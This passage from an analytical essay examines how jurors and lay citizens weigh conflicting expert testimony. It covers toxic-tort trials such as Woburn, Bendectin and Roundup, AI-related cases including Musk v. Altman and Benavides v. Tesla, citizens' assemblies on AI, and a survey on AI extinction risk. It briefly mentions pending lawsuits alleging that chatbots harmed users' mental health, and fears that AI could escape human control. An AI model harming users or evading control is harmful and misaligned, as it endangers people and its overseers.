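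So the legal system as a whole got Bendectin right, even though several juries didn't. This is the best evidence in the debate for strict gatekeeping. Sanders still thinks most of the rulings excluding the plaintiffs' experts were questionable, because scientific validity is a matter of degree and the testimony was not so bad that it would have been unreasonable to hear it. In his view, judges wanted to save time and protect juries from marginal science, but the jurors' main problem was the way trials present science, which excluding a few experts does not change.

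His diagnosis is convincing, but it gives a judge no guidance for the next trial. A judge who knows that the scientific evidence heavily favors one side can prevent a wrong verdict by excluding the opposing testimony, whereas better trial procedure may take decades to arrive. But a judge can do this safely only once the science has matured. Sanders notes in *The Bendectin Litigation* that the studies developed alongside the lawsuits, so the first Bendectin juries had less evidence than the judges who later overruled them.

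### Asbestos workers in Texas

Causation was a much smaller problem in the asbestos trial that Selvin and Picus (1987) studied in *Debate Over Jury Performance*, because the disease was asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that is by definition caused by asbestos. In 1984 a federal court in Texas tried the claims of four insulation workers or their widows, who had sued ten manufacturers for failing to warn of the danger. The jury awarded $3.9 million in compensation, plus $4 million in punitive damages against four of the companies.

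Selvin and Picus interviewed the jurors and found that they had trouble remembering and following the judge's instructions, misapplied some of the evidence, and awarded the plaintiffs money for expenses they were not supposed to consider. The jurors reached agreement easily, mostly because they had made up their minds before deliberating, unlike the jurors on the Arizona tapes, whose discussions were tentative. According to Vidmar, they judged the experts on the merits, but also on personality and behaviour.

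The jurors' largest scientific mistake was to expect asbestosis to progress the same way in every plaintiff. As Hans tells it, the plaintiffs' expert testified that the disease is progressive, and the jurors set the awards on the assumption that the less ill plaintiffs would end up as sick as the one who was very ill. The disease actually takes a different course in different people, but the defence called nobody to explain this.

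It is hard to blame the jurors for that error, because they acted on an expert's claim that no other expert disputed. Even a well-informed juror would have needed to know some lung medicine to object. Goldman's indirect evidence would also have misled them, since a claim that the other side leaves unanswered normally deserves more trust. Jurors can weigh a disagreement between experts only if the lawyers present one.

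No expert misled the jurors into adding a sum for legal fees, but here too the court had left a gap in its instructions. Americans usually pay their own lawyers whether they win or lose, and Diamond and Salerno point out that courts tend not to tell jurors how to handle this. A juror who wants to compensate a widow in full will notice that her lawyer will take part of the money, and may add more to cover it.

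### The wells at Woburn

The next case came from Woburn, a town north of Boston, and its jury heard much disagreement between experts. By 1982, eight children living within about a square mile in Woburn had leukaemia. Two of the town's wells, G and H, had supplied their homes from 1964 until 1979, when the state found industrial solvents, chiefly trichloroethylene (TCE), in the water and closed the wells. Eight families sued W. R. Grace, which had a machine shop near the wells, and Beatrice Foods, which had owned a tannery there.

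The judge, Walter Skinner, divided the trial into phases. In the first, in 1986, the jury had to decide only whether the companies' chemicals had reached the wells. The six jurors heard 78 days of testimony, according to SERC's *Contaminant Arrival Times at Wells G and H* (2008), a teaching resource for geology students. The families' expert thought solvents would reach the wells in under three years. Grace's expert thought they could not have arrived by the time the wells closed, and Beatrice's expert testified that they would never arrive, because water could not pass under the river in between. All three experts used different methods to interpret the same measurements.

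For *Contaminated Verdict* (Pacelle, 1986), the journalist Mitchell Pacelle interviewed five of the six jurors. He writes that many of them had found it "all but impossible" to believe one expert over another. This is a clear case of Learned Hand's problem, and no cue to the experts' reliability settled it for them. One of the families' experts taught at Princeton and had superb credentials, but a defence lawyer showed that he had not studied some of the government's data.

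Judge Skinner asked the jurors to answer four written questions about each company. For Beatrice they stopped after answering no to the first. In plain English, the questions about Grace and the jury's answers were:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did solvents dumped at the site after October 1964 contribute substantially to contaminating the wells before they closed? | Yes |
| When did they first do so? | Not determined |
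| Was this the result of Grace's negligence? | Yes |
| When did the negligently dumped solvents first contribute substantially? | September 1973 |

The last answer contradicts the second, because jurors who could not tell when any of Grace's solvents reached the wells could not know when the negligently dumped ones did. The jurors had misread the fourth question, whose original wording was very hard to follow, and thought it asked when Grace had dumped enough to eventually contaminate the wells. One juror suggested September 1973 because the factory had closed a drain then. Skinner threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial, and Grace settled for about $8 million.

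Pacelle blames the judge and the lawyers. They had argued over the wording for a day and a half, and all six jurors misunderstood the final version. The families' lawyer also failed to explain why the dates mattered. Without a date, he could not show in the next phase that the children had drunk contaminated water before they became ill. Skinner told the jurors afterwards that he had not made this clear enough. Keating, apparently the lawyer who defended Grace, instead calls the jury "virtually clueless" about how to decide and describes its verdict as a compromise.

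The jurors' accounts partly support him. They told Pacelle they understood the first question easily, yet they spent eight days on it and split three to three over Grace. Then the foreman announced that he needed heart surgery, which meant starting again with a replacement. He listed the evidence for and against each company and asked everyone to argue the other side. That was a good method, and within a day the two jurors who had favoured the companies conceded on Grace, while the firmest opponent of the companies conceded on Beatrice. One of the two later said he had been comfortable blaming Grace because he knew that "not determined" would give the families little to work with. Clearer questions would have prevented the contradiction but would not have shown the jurors which hydrogeologist was right.

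### What the groundwater model found

Later research suggests the jury may have blamed the wrong company. Maura Metheny and Scott Bair of Ohio State University built a computer model of how solvents moved underground from five contaminated properties, using data that nobody had at the time of the trial. According to Innovations Report's *Computer model offers new tool to probe woburn toxic waste site*, they found that Grace's solvents probably either never reached the wells or arrived only around the time the wells closed. Most of the TCE probably came from the Beatrice land and a trucking company's property.

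Several scenarios fit the measurements about equally well, so the model cannot show which one is correct, and Metheny and Bair say that it cannot be used to assign liability. A page from Harvard argues that evidence from the Environmental Protection Agency proves that Grace's TCE reached the wells.

Even if the model is right and solvents came from Beatrice's property, the jury's verdict that Beatrice was not liable may have been legally correct. Skinner had told the jurors that Beatrice could be responsible only for what happened after August 1968, when it learned that the wells were drawing down the water under its land. Most of the evidence of dumping there concerned earlier years.

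The jury's answer of "not determined" also looks better now than it did in 1986. It ruined the families' case, but it was an honest response to experts whose estimates ranged from three years to never. If the model is right, it was closer to the truth than the estimate given by the families' expert.

The jurors never got to decide whether the water caused the leukaemia, but later research lends some support to the families' claim that it did. Bair and Metheny, in *Concentrations of TCE + PCE from Municipal Wells G and H*, estimate that more than 4,000 homes received water with contamination above the federal safety limit. They also cite a study that found 24 cases of childhood leukaemia in Woburn between 1969 and 1997, when about 11 would have been expected. The same study found a link between the disease and the mother's exposure to the well water during pregnancy. A related paper, *Concentrations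 of TCE and Other Toxics Delivered to the Plaintiffs' Homes* (Metheny and Bair, 2004), uses a model to estimate that the mothers of six of the seven plaintiff children were exposed while pregnant.

Twenty-four cases against 11 is a ratio of about 2.2, which the formula converts to a 54 percent chance that any given case was one of the extra ones. That figure is not enough on its own, because researchers studied Woburn after people had already noticed a cluster, and some clusters occur by chance. The ratio also doesn't identify the cause of the extra cases. The link with exposure in pregnancy is better evidence, though that study could not separate the effects of different contaminants.

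### Lempert's thirteen trials

People tend to write up case histories like these when something has gone wrong. Lempert (1993), in *Civil Juries and Complex Cases*, tried to be more systematic. He gathered thirteen jury trials (Vidmar counts twelve) that were complex in length or subject and that a scholar or journalist had examined seriously. They included disputes over trade secrets, junk bonds and competition between companies, as well as the Texas asbestos trial and Woburn. He rated how defensible each verdict was.

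Hans reports that eleven of the thirteen verdicts were highly or moderately defensible and two were not. She uses the asbestos and Woburn trials to illustrate the weak verdicts, and accepts Lempert's view that lawyers and judges caused much of the trouble in those trials. Based on Lempert's review, the studies of judge-jury agreement and the Arizona deliberations, she concludes that failing to understand the science rarely seems to lead juries to a wrong decision.

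Lempert's thirteen cases add only a little support for that conclusion. If they were a random sample, the true share of defensible verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 98 percent. They weren't random, and the most likely bias is against juries, since smooth trials attract less attention. The mix of cases matters more for toxic torts. The only toxic torts Hans names among the thirteen, the asbestos and Woburn trials, are also her two examples of failure. The good results seem to come mostly from business disputes.

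The ratings are not very independent either. Lempert made them himself, knowing each verdict and working from other people's accounts of the trials. Some of those accounts may have been too harsh. Vidmar reports Lempert's warning that journalists often interviewed jurors weeks or months later, when they had forgotten much of what they once understood, and that a confused juror may assume everyone else was confused too. Lempert's standard was also lenient. A verdict could meet it by being close to what a judge would have decided or by seeming fair and reasonable, even if it was wrong by the later science. In a stricter study, several raters, including specialists in the science, would read the transcripts without knowing the verdicts.

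### Split verdicts over talc and Roundup

Juries have again reached opposite verdicts in the most prominent recent toxic torts, where the science is less settled than in the older Bendectin and Woburn cases.

In 2018 a St. Louis jury awarded $4.69 billion to 22 women who blamed Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder for their ovarian cancer. An appeals court later cut the award to about $2.1 billion. In 2021 another St. Louis jury rejected three women's claims against the company. Studies that ask women with and without the disease about their past use of powder tend to find a relative risk of around 1.3, while studies that follow women forward in time have found a weaker link or none. At 1.3, the formula gives only a 23 percent chance that powder caused a given case. But the plaintiffs also argued that the talc contained asbestos, which the company denied, so their claims did not rest on those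 studies alone. In 2024 IARC classified talc as probably carcinogenic, as it had glyphosate.

Juries in Roundup trials have also reached different verdicts. They will probably hear fewer cases, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court barred failure-to-warn claims like Hardeman's.

Some of the split may reflect jurors' views of Monsanto's conduct rather than the science. Judge Chhabria found credible evidence on both sides of the scientific question, but in the same passage he called the company's approach to safety "reprehensible", though he noted mitigating evidence. Jurors who hear about a company's conduct and the epidemiology in the same trial may let their view of one affect their view of the other. This is less likely in Hardeman's case, because his jurors decided causation first, in a separate phase.

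### Incompetence or a close question

When juries split on a question with one true answer, some of them must be wrong. How much this says against them depends on the evidence. Juries that split evenly are right half the time, whatever they have heard. A perfect jury would always choose the likelier side, so its accuracy depends on how lopsided the evidence is:

| Chance that the likelier side is right | Accuracy of a perfect jury | Accuracy of juries that split evenly | Cost of the split |
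|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | none |
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 40 points |

Inconsistent verdicts are therefore a serious fault only when the evidence strongly favors one side. Even when the evidence is balanced, they are unfair to the people involved, since one patient can win millions of dollars while another with the same claim gets nothing.

The best way to measure inconsistency is to show one trial to many juries. Lawyers for the asbestos maker Johns-Manville presented the same evidence to several mock juries, and Reason's *To Err Is…* (1988) cites the exercise as an illustration of how inconsistent jurors can be. Real verdicts are harder to compare because the facts differ between cases. A Roundup plaintiff who sprayed every week for thirty years should win more often than one who sprayed twice a summer, even before identical juries.

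The verdicts can be compared by how far experts outside the courtroom agree. By the time of the later Bendectin trials, most scientists rejected the families' claims, so verdicts for the families belong near the bottom of the table. Those verdicts were failures, whether one blames the jurors or the trial. Scientific authorities disagree about glyphosate, and Chhabria, who had studied the evidence at length, thought the question was still open, so the Roundup verdicts belong nearer the top.

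However, they may not belong at the very top. Regulators in several countries have sided with the EPA, which suggests that scientific opinion is less evenly divided than the verdicts are. Chhabria was describing the evidence presented at trial, where each side had its own experts and a fair chance to be heard. If Sanders is right that trials hide the weight of scientific opinion, they could hide it from judges as well as jurors.

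## Lay people who have heard experts on AI: trials, assemblies and a public debate

The Roundup juries could hear about decades of studies of people who had used the product, but some of the most serious claims about AI concern systems that nobody has built yet. Very few lay people have judged those claims after hearing from experts. The closest examples so far are a handful of trials, four organised deliberations and a survey of the audience at a public event.

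### What jurors could hear in Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. He later sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming they had betrayed its charitable mission by turning it into a profit-making business. His lawyers wanted the jury to understand why the mission mattered, so they hired Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for nearly fifty years, to testify about its dangers.

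OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers not to let Russell testify. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* reports that the motion called him a "prominent AI doomer", and notes that Altman himself had signed a warning about extinction. Local News Matters reports that at a hearing in March 2026, OpenAI's lawyer objected in particular to a figure he attributed to Russell, a 1 to 3 percent risk of an existential disaster each year for ten years. (If the risk stayed constant, the total would be 10 to 26 percent over the decade.) The lawyer argued that the figure had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers replied that Russell cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that the risk exists.

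In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers ruled on Russell's opinions one by one:

| Russell's opinion | Ruling |
|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Admitted |
| Without more progress in understanding and controlling it, AI poses substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider harm to society | Admitted |
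| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) despite the risks | Admitted |
| If nobody deals with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic | Excluded |

(AGI usually means AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks.)

She excluded the last opinion partly because Musk's side had confirmed that Russell did not adopt the extinction probabilities in his report as his own, and an expert may not just repeat what others have said. She also thought the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed any value such unsupported figures had as evidence.

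Goldman's reasoning supports the first of these points. If Russell repeats a figure without having checked it, he adds no evidence for it, and OpenAI's lawyers could not have cross-examined the people who produced it. But the judge did not find that the risk of catastrophe is unreal. An expert who made his own estimate and defended the method might have more success in another case.

Musk's lawyer, Steve Molo, tried again on April 30, shortly before Russell was due to testify. According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), he complained that the jury would not hear about risks that scientists accept. Gonzalez Rogers answered that Russell could discuss the risks she had found credible, and that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". She added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day.

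Russell testified the following week, for $5,000 an hour. He told jurors about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users drawn into psychosis by emotional attachment, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. He also described a winner-take-all race to develop AGI. He was Musk's only expert on the technology itself. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) notes that his role was to describe the pressures on the whole industry, not to assess OpenAI's safety policies.

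The jurors still heard that AI might kill everyone, because Musk had told them so earlier in the trial. But they heard it from a plaintiff who owned a rival AI company, not from the witness best able to explain it and answer questions about it under cross-examination.

On May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

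The verdict doesn't show how jurors weigh expert claims about AI risk. They had to decide whether Musk had missed the deadline, which depended on what he knew about OpenAI's plans and when he knew it. Jurors could have reached the same answer whether or not they believed Russell's testimony.

The case does show how a judge may screen such claims. Gonzalez Rogers let in a general account of AI's risks and kept out the most contested part. If other judges do the same, jurors will seldom hear experts argue about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. But this was one ruling in a dispute over a charity's promises. In a case about harm caused by an AI system, the size of the risk might be the main issue, and a judge would have more reason to let experts argue about it.

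### Juries that judged an AI system

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, by contrast, jurors had to decide whether an AI system was defective. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

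The plaintiffs' experts identified three alleged defects in the design, as summarised by Quimbee, a legal education company:

- Tesla had designed Autopilot only for divided highways with limited access, but drivers could switch it on wherever the road had lane markings.
- If a driver took his hands off the wheel for too long, Autopilot turned itself off, but he could restart it immediately by shifting into park and back into drive.
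- Autopilot did not warn McGee or brake when it detected obstacles, including a pedestrian.

Tesla blamed McGee, who had accepted responsibility from the start and had overridden the system by keeping his foot on the accelerator. Before the trial, Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to exclude three of the plaintiffs' experts and decide the case without a jury (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*). She let the most important design claims go to trial, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

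One of those experts, Mary Cummings, had advised the federal road safety agency. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Jury blames Tesla software in Florida death*, she testified that Autopilot lacked safeguards found in competing systems from GM and Ford, which tracked the driver's eyes. Tesla's system required only an occasional touch on the steering wheel. Jurors could follow this argument without knowing how the software recognised a pedestrian. Her argument resembles the yardstick in Diamond and Casper's price-fixing trial, which mock jurors found clearer than a statistical model.

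In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, and Tesla's share of that was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued in a later motion that no reliable expert evidence supported the verdict. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and observers expected Tesla to appeal.

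The jurors evidently did not accept that McGee alone was to blame, but they assigned him two thirds of the responsibility. They may have reached that split by weighing the experts' arguments carefully or by compromising with each other. Nobody has an independent measure of the right percentage.

Tesla's behaviour after the crash may also have influenced the jurors. Fortune (2025) reports that the company repeatedly denied having certain crash data until a forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered it. Jurors who learned this had good reason to doubt what Tesla told them about the crash, and some may then have doubted what it told them about the design. The jury awarded punitive damages of more than four times Tesla's share of the compensation, which suggests that it thought badly of the company's conduct.

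An earlier jury had sided with Tesla in a lawsuit over a different fatal crash. InsideEVs' *Tesla Wins First U.S. Jury Trial Involving Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the 12 jurors deliberated for four days and voted 9 to 3. The two verdicts do not conflict, because the earlier jury found no manufacturing defect, meaning no departure from the car's own design, while the Benavides jury had to judge the design itself. In the earlier case, Tesla also said that the driver had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on.

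These trials are much better evidence than Musk's of how jurors handle technical claims about AI. But the jurors were judging a product that people already used and a crash that had already happened. They could compare the product with its rivals, and the evidence in *Benavides* included recovered data about the crash.

Lawsuits over chatbots may give jurors a harder problem. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a list of cases published by an app maker, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of October 25, 2026. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs a companion chatbot, over the death of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in 2025, but the parties settled, and the case ended in October 2026 without a trial.

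Many other claims are pending. Early in 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped 13 lawsuits blaming ChatGPT for severe harm to users' mental health (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026)). On October 14, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026)). If the private suits reach trial, jurors will have to decide specific causation, as Hardeman's jurors did, and ask whether a user's crisis would have happened without ChatGPT.

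VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect lawyers to read AI executives' warnings to juries, because liability can depend on whether a company foresaw the harm. By Goldman's reasoning about interests, jurors could reasonably trust an executive who admits his product is dangerous more than one who says it is safe. But a general warning about AI is weak evidence that a particular chatbot harmed a particular teenager.

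### Assemblies and deliberative polls

Outside court, several organisers have gathered ordinary people to learn about AI and recommend what to do about it. In a citizens' assembly, a group chosen largely by lot hears evidence, discusses it and makes recommendations. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of people before and after they read briefing materials, talk in small groups and question experts.

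Two assemblies have covered AI in general. The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran the US Public Assembly on High Risk AI in October 2023 and describes it in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (2024). The Swiss university EPFL held the other in November 2025, and its AI Center published the results in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Stanford researchers ran two deliberative polls on narrower subjects, which they summarise in the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* and *People Shaping AI*.

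| Event | Participants | Question | Who briefed them | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Public Assembly, October 2023 | 40 people, over eight days by video | What harm could AI do in health care, web search, face recognition and public administration, and who should answer for it? | Eight computer scientists and AI ethicists | Afterwards, nearly all felt able to explain what AI is |
| Stanford national poll, October 2025 | 202 people nationally and 52 in Colorado | Should governments adopt the rules in a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people? | Written briefing materials, as well as the usual expert sessions | The lab's summary leaves the results to a separate report |
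| Stanford forum on AI agents, November 2025 | 503 people in the United States and India | How should companies develop and deploy AI systems that act on a user's behalf? | Expert panels, with briefings vetted by academics and nonprofits | Conclusions, without before-and-after figures |
| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | 40 people, over four days | What should Switzerland do about AI? | Speakers including an EPFL professor, two national legislators and Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++ | A more favourable view of AI |

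Zhang concludes that ordinary people can learn how AI works. Her evidence is that nearly all the participants said they were informed enough to tell someone what AI is and does. This is encouraging, but it is only a self-rating. To measure learning, organisers would need to quiz participants before and after the event, and give the same quiz to similar people who did not attend.

In Switzerland, 39 participants completed a survey at the end. On average, they reported a more favourable view of AI than they had started with, and the change was statistically significant. This shift may or may not reflect better judgement. A participant might warm to AI because they learned that one of their fears was groundless, or because they enjoyed being hosted by an AI research centre for four days.

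EPFL's role as host is also awkward because Marcel Salathé, a professor at its AI Center, gave the introductory lecture, and one of the assembly's 20 proposals asks for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL as a possible recipient. The participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people new to a subject can't easily tell what a briefing has left out. However, they may have favoured universities before they arrived. In a survey of 734 residents before the assembly, 57 percent trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 percent for technology companies.

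The participants were also unusually willing to take part. EPFL wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses, and 177 people (2.5 percent) volunteered to spend two weekends discussing AI. It then weighted the final draw to balance age, sex, education and politics. That made the group more like the population, but it could not correct for whatever led these people to volunteer. Juries have less of this problem because jury service is compulsory.

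In Stanford's forum on AI agents, participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial uses. They indicated that they would be open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, collaborated on the forum. The participants' answer is convenient for companies that want to sell agents, though it could still be sensible. Asking how companies should deploy agents may encourage people to look for acceptable conditions instead of asking whether some uses are too dangerous to allow. Having outsiders review the briefings for balance helps, but a trial has a stronger check because each side's lawyers can challenge what the other side's experts say.

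The national poll has the best design for measuring changes of opinion because it had control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. If opinion shifted because of something in the news that month, it should have shifted in the control groups too. On a question that divides people evenly, the two national groups would have to differ by about 9 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. In Colorado the difference would have to be about 18 points, so that comparison could miss quite large effects. A clear difference would show that deliberating changes people's opinions, but not that it makes those opinions more accurate.

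Accuracy is also hard to define for much of what these groups discussed, because the questions were partly about values. Most of Zhang's participants wanted government agencies and courts, rather than developers, to decide who is accountable when an AI system causes harm. They also agreed that a system that violates people's rights does serious harm even when it is "technically correct". Experts can explain how often face recognition makes mistakes, but deciding how much privacy to give up for it also requires a value judgment.

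None of this shows much about how people would choose between researchers who disagree about whether advanced AI could escape human control. In Switzerland, 63 percent of the residents surveyed were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. In its preamble, the assembly calls for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions autonomously, but its 20 proposals cover subjects such as education, jobs, copyright and cybercrime.

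### An hour on extinction at Harvard

At one event, lay people were asked to judge the risk of extinction. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from academics and people in AI safety. For example, he asked whether language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Soares could answer every objection and no opposing expert could reply, so this was not a debate between two experts.

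The two men report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). They asked the audience how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5 percent to above 95 percent. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after the event.

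The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent, using the midpoints of the ranges. This overstates the change, because the median could only jump from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one the second time and six gave a lower one. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent.

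Those who had known least about the subject moved most:

| How much they already knew about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had heard nothing about the arguments. People rated their own knowledge.)

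The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17 to 28 percent, and confidence increased most among those who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had gained clarity and updated their beliefs. But a persuasive talk with a serious mistake could have made people just as confident.

As the table shows, the groups gave similar estimates before the event, but afterwards the newcomers gave higher ones than the better-informed attendees. The newcomers may have learned arguments that the others already knew, but that alone should have left the two groups' estimates close together. Perhaps the newcomers heard too little of the other side in an hour, or the better-informed attendees had become too set in their views to respond to good arguments. The groups are small, and only two of the ten self-described experts changed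 their answers.

The audience was far from typical, since its members had chosen to attend a talk about AI causing extinction. Kestin and Soares compare the audience's answers with a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5 percent and mean 16.2 percent. The gap does not prove the audience wrong. Nobody knows the true probability, AI improved enormously between the two surveys, and the researchers were not asked to assume that companies would go ahead unimpeded.

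Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to give higher answers after the talk, although the survey was anonymous. They also had no control group, and Soares was helping to measure the effect of his own argument.

The Harvard audience became more worried about AI, while the Swiss participants came to view it more favourably. Both groups could have learned something true, because a technology can be both useful and dangerous. But the Harvard audience heard an author warning of extinction and the Swiss participants heard from a university's AI centre, so both changes are in the direction one might expect. Researchers could test whether such audiences respond to the quality of the arguments by running a planted-flaw experiment on AI risk, in which an opposing expert replies to both the sound argument and the flawed one.

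## How far the findings carry from jurors to citizens judging AI risk

Research on juries may help to show how well ordinary people could judge AI risk, but only if what is true of jurors is also true of citizens. The argument that it is has four premises:

- Jurors judge conflicting experts tolerably well.
- They manage this largely because of the conditions of a trial.
- Citizens have those conditions, or someone could provide them.
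- The dangers of advanced AI are the kind of question that juries decide.

If all four are true, citizens could judge experts' conflicting claims about AI risk tolerably well too.

The claim that jurors do tolerably well is best supported for ordinary cases. In *Jury Ignorance and Political Ignorance* (2014), the legal scholar Ilya Somin reviews much of the same evidence as Hans, including the finding that the Arizona jurors' mistakes about the law changed the damages in seven of the fifty cases but never the verdict. He is much less confident about complex scientific cases, and the planted-flaw experiments and the Bendectin trials support his doubts. A citizen assessing AI risk faces a problem more like that of the first Bendectin juries than that of a jury in a car accident case.

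### Why jurors have more reason to pay attention

Somin nevertheless thinks jurors probably do better than voters. His explanation starts with rational ignorance. He estimates that one vote has about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding a presidential election, so a person who studies policy only to vote well gains almost nothing, and many people don't study it. In 2009, only 24 percent of Americans knew that the "cap and trade" bill, which the House of Representatives had recently passed to limit global warming, concerned the environment. Almost twice as many thought it was about health care or Wall Street. By contrast, a juror's vote often decides the case, and it nearly always can when the verdict must be unanimous.

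His comparison uses a simple formula. The value of casting the right vote is

p × w × B

where p is the chance that the vote is decisive, B is what the right outcome is worth to other people, and w is how much the person cares about a benefit to others compared with the same benefit to himself. Somin sets w at 1/1,000. In a trial over $100,000, with p between 50 and 100 percent, the right vote is worth $50 to $100 to the juror. He puts the right vote in a presidential election at about $15, which implies that the better candidate is worth about $900 billion to the country.

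By these figures, the juror has only three to seven times as much reason to get it right, and a voter worried about AI could have more reason than either. Suppose she believes one candidate's policies would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, according to *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024). At that value, the reduction is worth $34 trillion to 340 million Americans, and the right vote is worth about $570 to her. But this gives people a reason to study AI only if they already think the stakes are that high.

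What people have to give up to pay attention may therefore matter more than the value of their vote. As Somin points out, a juror has little else to do during the trial, so a modest sense of duty is enough to make her listen. A voter has to give up her evenings to learn about the issues. The juror also has a narrow question to answer and must hear both sides, whereas people who follow politics closely often choose sources they already agree with.

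### Which conditions someone could provide

Members of a citizens' assembly fall somewhere between jurors and voters:

| Condition | Juror | Voter | Assembly member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive vote | Often, and nearly always if the verdict must be unanimous | Almost never | Has a real say in the recommendations, which a government can usually ignore |
| Compelled attention | Must attend the whole trial | No | Volunteers, then attends the sessions |
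| Screened experts | A judge screens them for reliability | No | The organisers choose them |
| Cross-examination | By a lawyer paid to find weaknesses | Only what journalists and rival politicians provide | Members ask their own questions |
| Selection for impartiality | The court removes people with a stake or an obvious bias | No | A lottery, often balanced by age and politics, among people who volunteered |
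| Deliberation | Required | Optional, and often with people who agree | Required |

Organisers could close much of the gap between assemblies and juries by hiring opposing lawyers to question every speaker, having a neutral person screen the experts, and paying members enough that busy or uninterested people would come. A government could promise in advance to follow the recommendations. This is feasible for a few hundred people, but not for a whole electorate. Other voters would have to learn from the assembly's report, or trust it because people like them wrote it.

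Somin doubts that jury-like bodies can decide broad policy even with such help. Trial juries do worst when the evidence is complex and the case raises wider policy questions, and political juries would face both problems all the time. They would also hear from partisan experts. He cites a critic who argued that members of a Welsh citizens' jury gave too much weight to what scientists told them.

Part of Somin's objection applies only to more ambitious schemes, such as a proposal to lock twelve randomly chosen voters per district away with the candidates for a week and let them decide the election. They would have to consider taxes, defence, trade and everything else. An assembly could instead consider one question about AI, such as whether a developer must pass an outside safety test before releasing a model. Somin accepts that political juries might work for small, discrete decisions. But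 a question like whether to slow down AI development is hard to keep small, because the answer also depends on what AI could do for medicine, what it will do to jobs, and how rival countries would respond.

A slowdown would itself provide time, which the table leaves out. AI systems can improve considerably between an assembly's first meeting and its final report, whereas the facts of Edwin Hardeman's case did not change while his jury was hearing it. With more time, organisers could hold longer hearings, researchers could run experiments on the disputed points, and forecasters could build up records for citizens to check. Similar delay helped the judges who ended the Bendectin litigation.

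But a slowdown would not make anyone's vote decisive or oblige anyone to listen. It would not subject AI companies' scientists to hostile questioning or remove people with a financial interest from the decision. The extra time would also come too late to help citizens decide whether to support a slowdown, because they would have to assess the risk first.

### When the answer becomes a mark of loyalty

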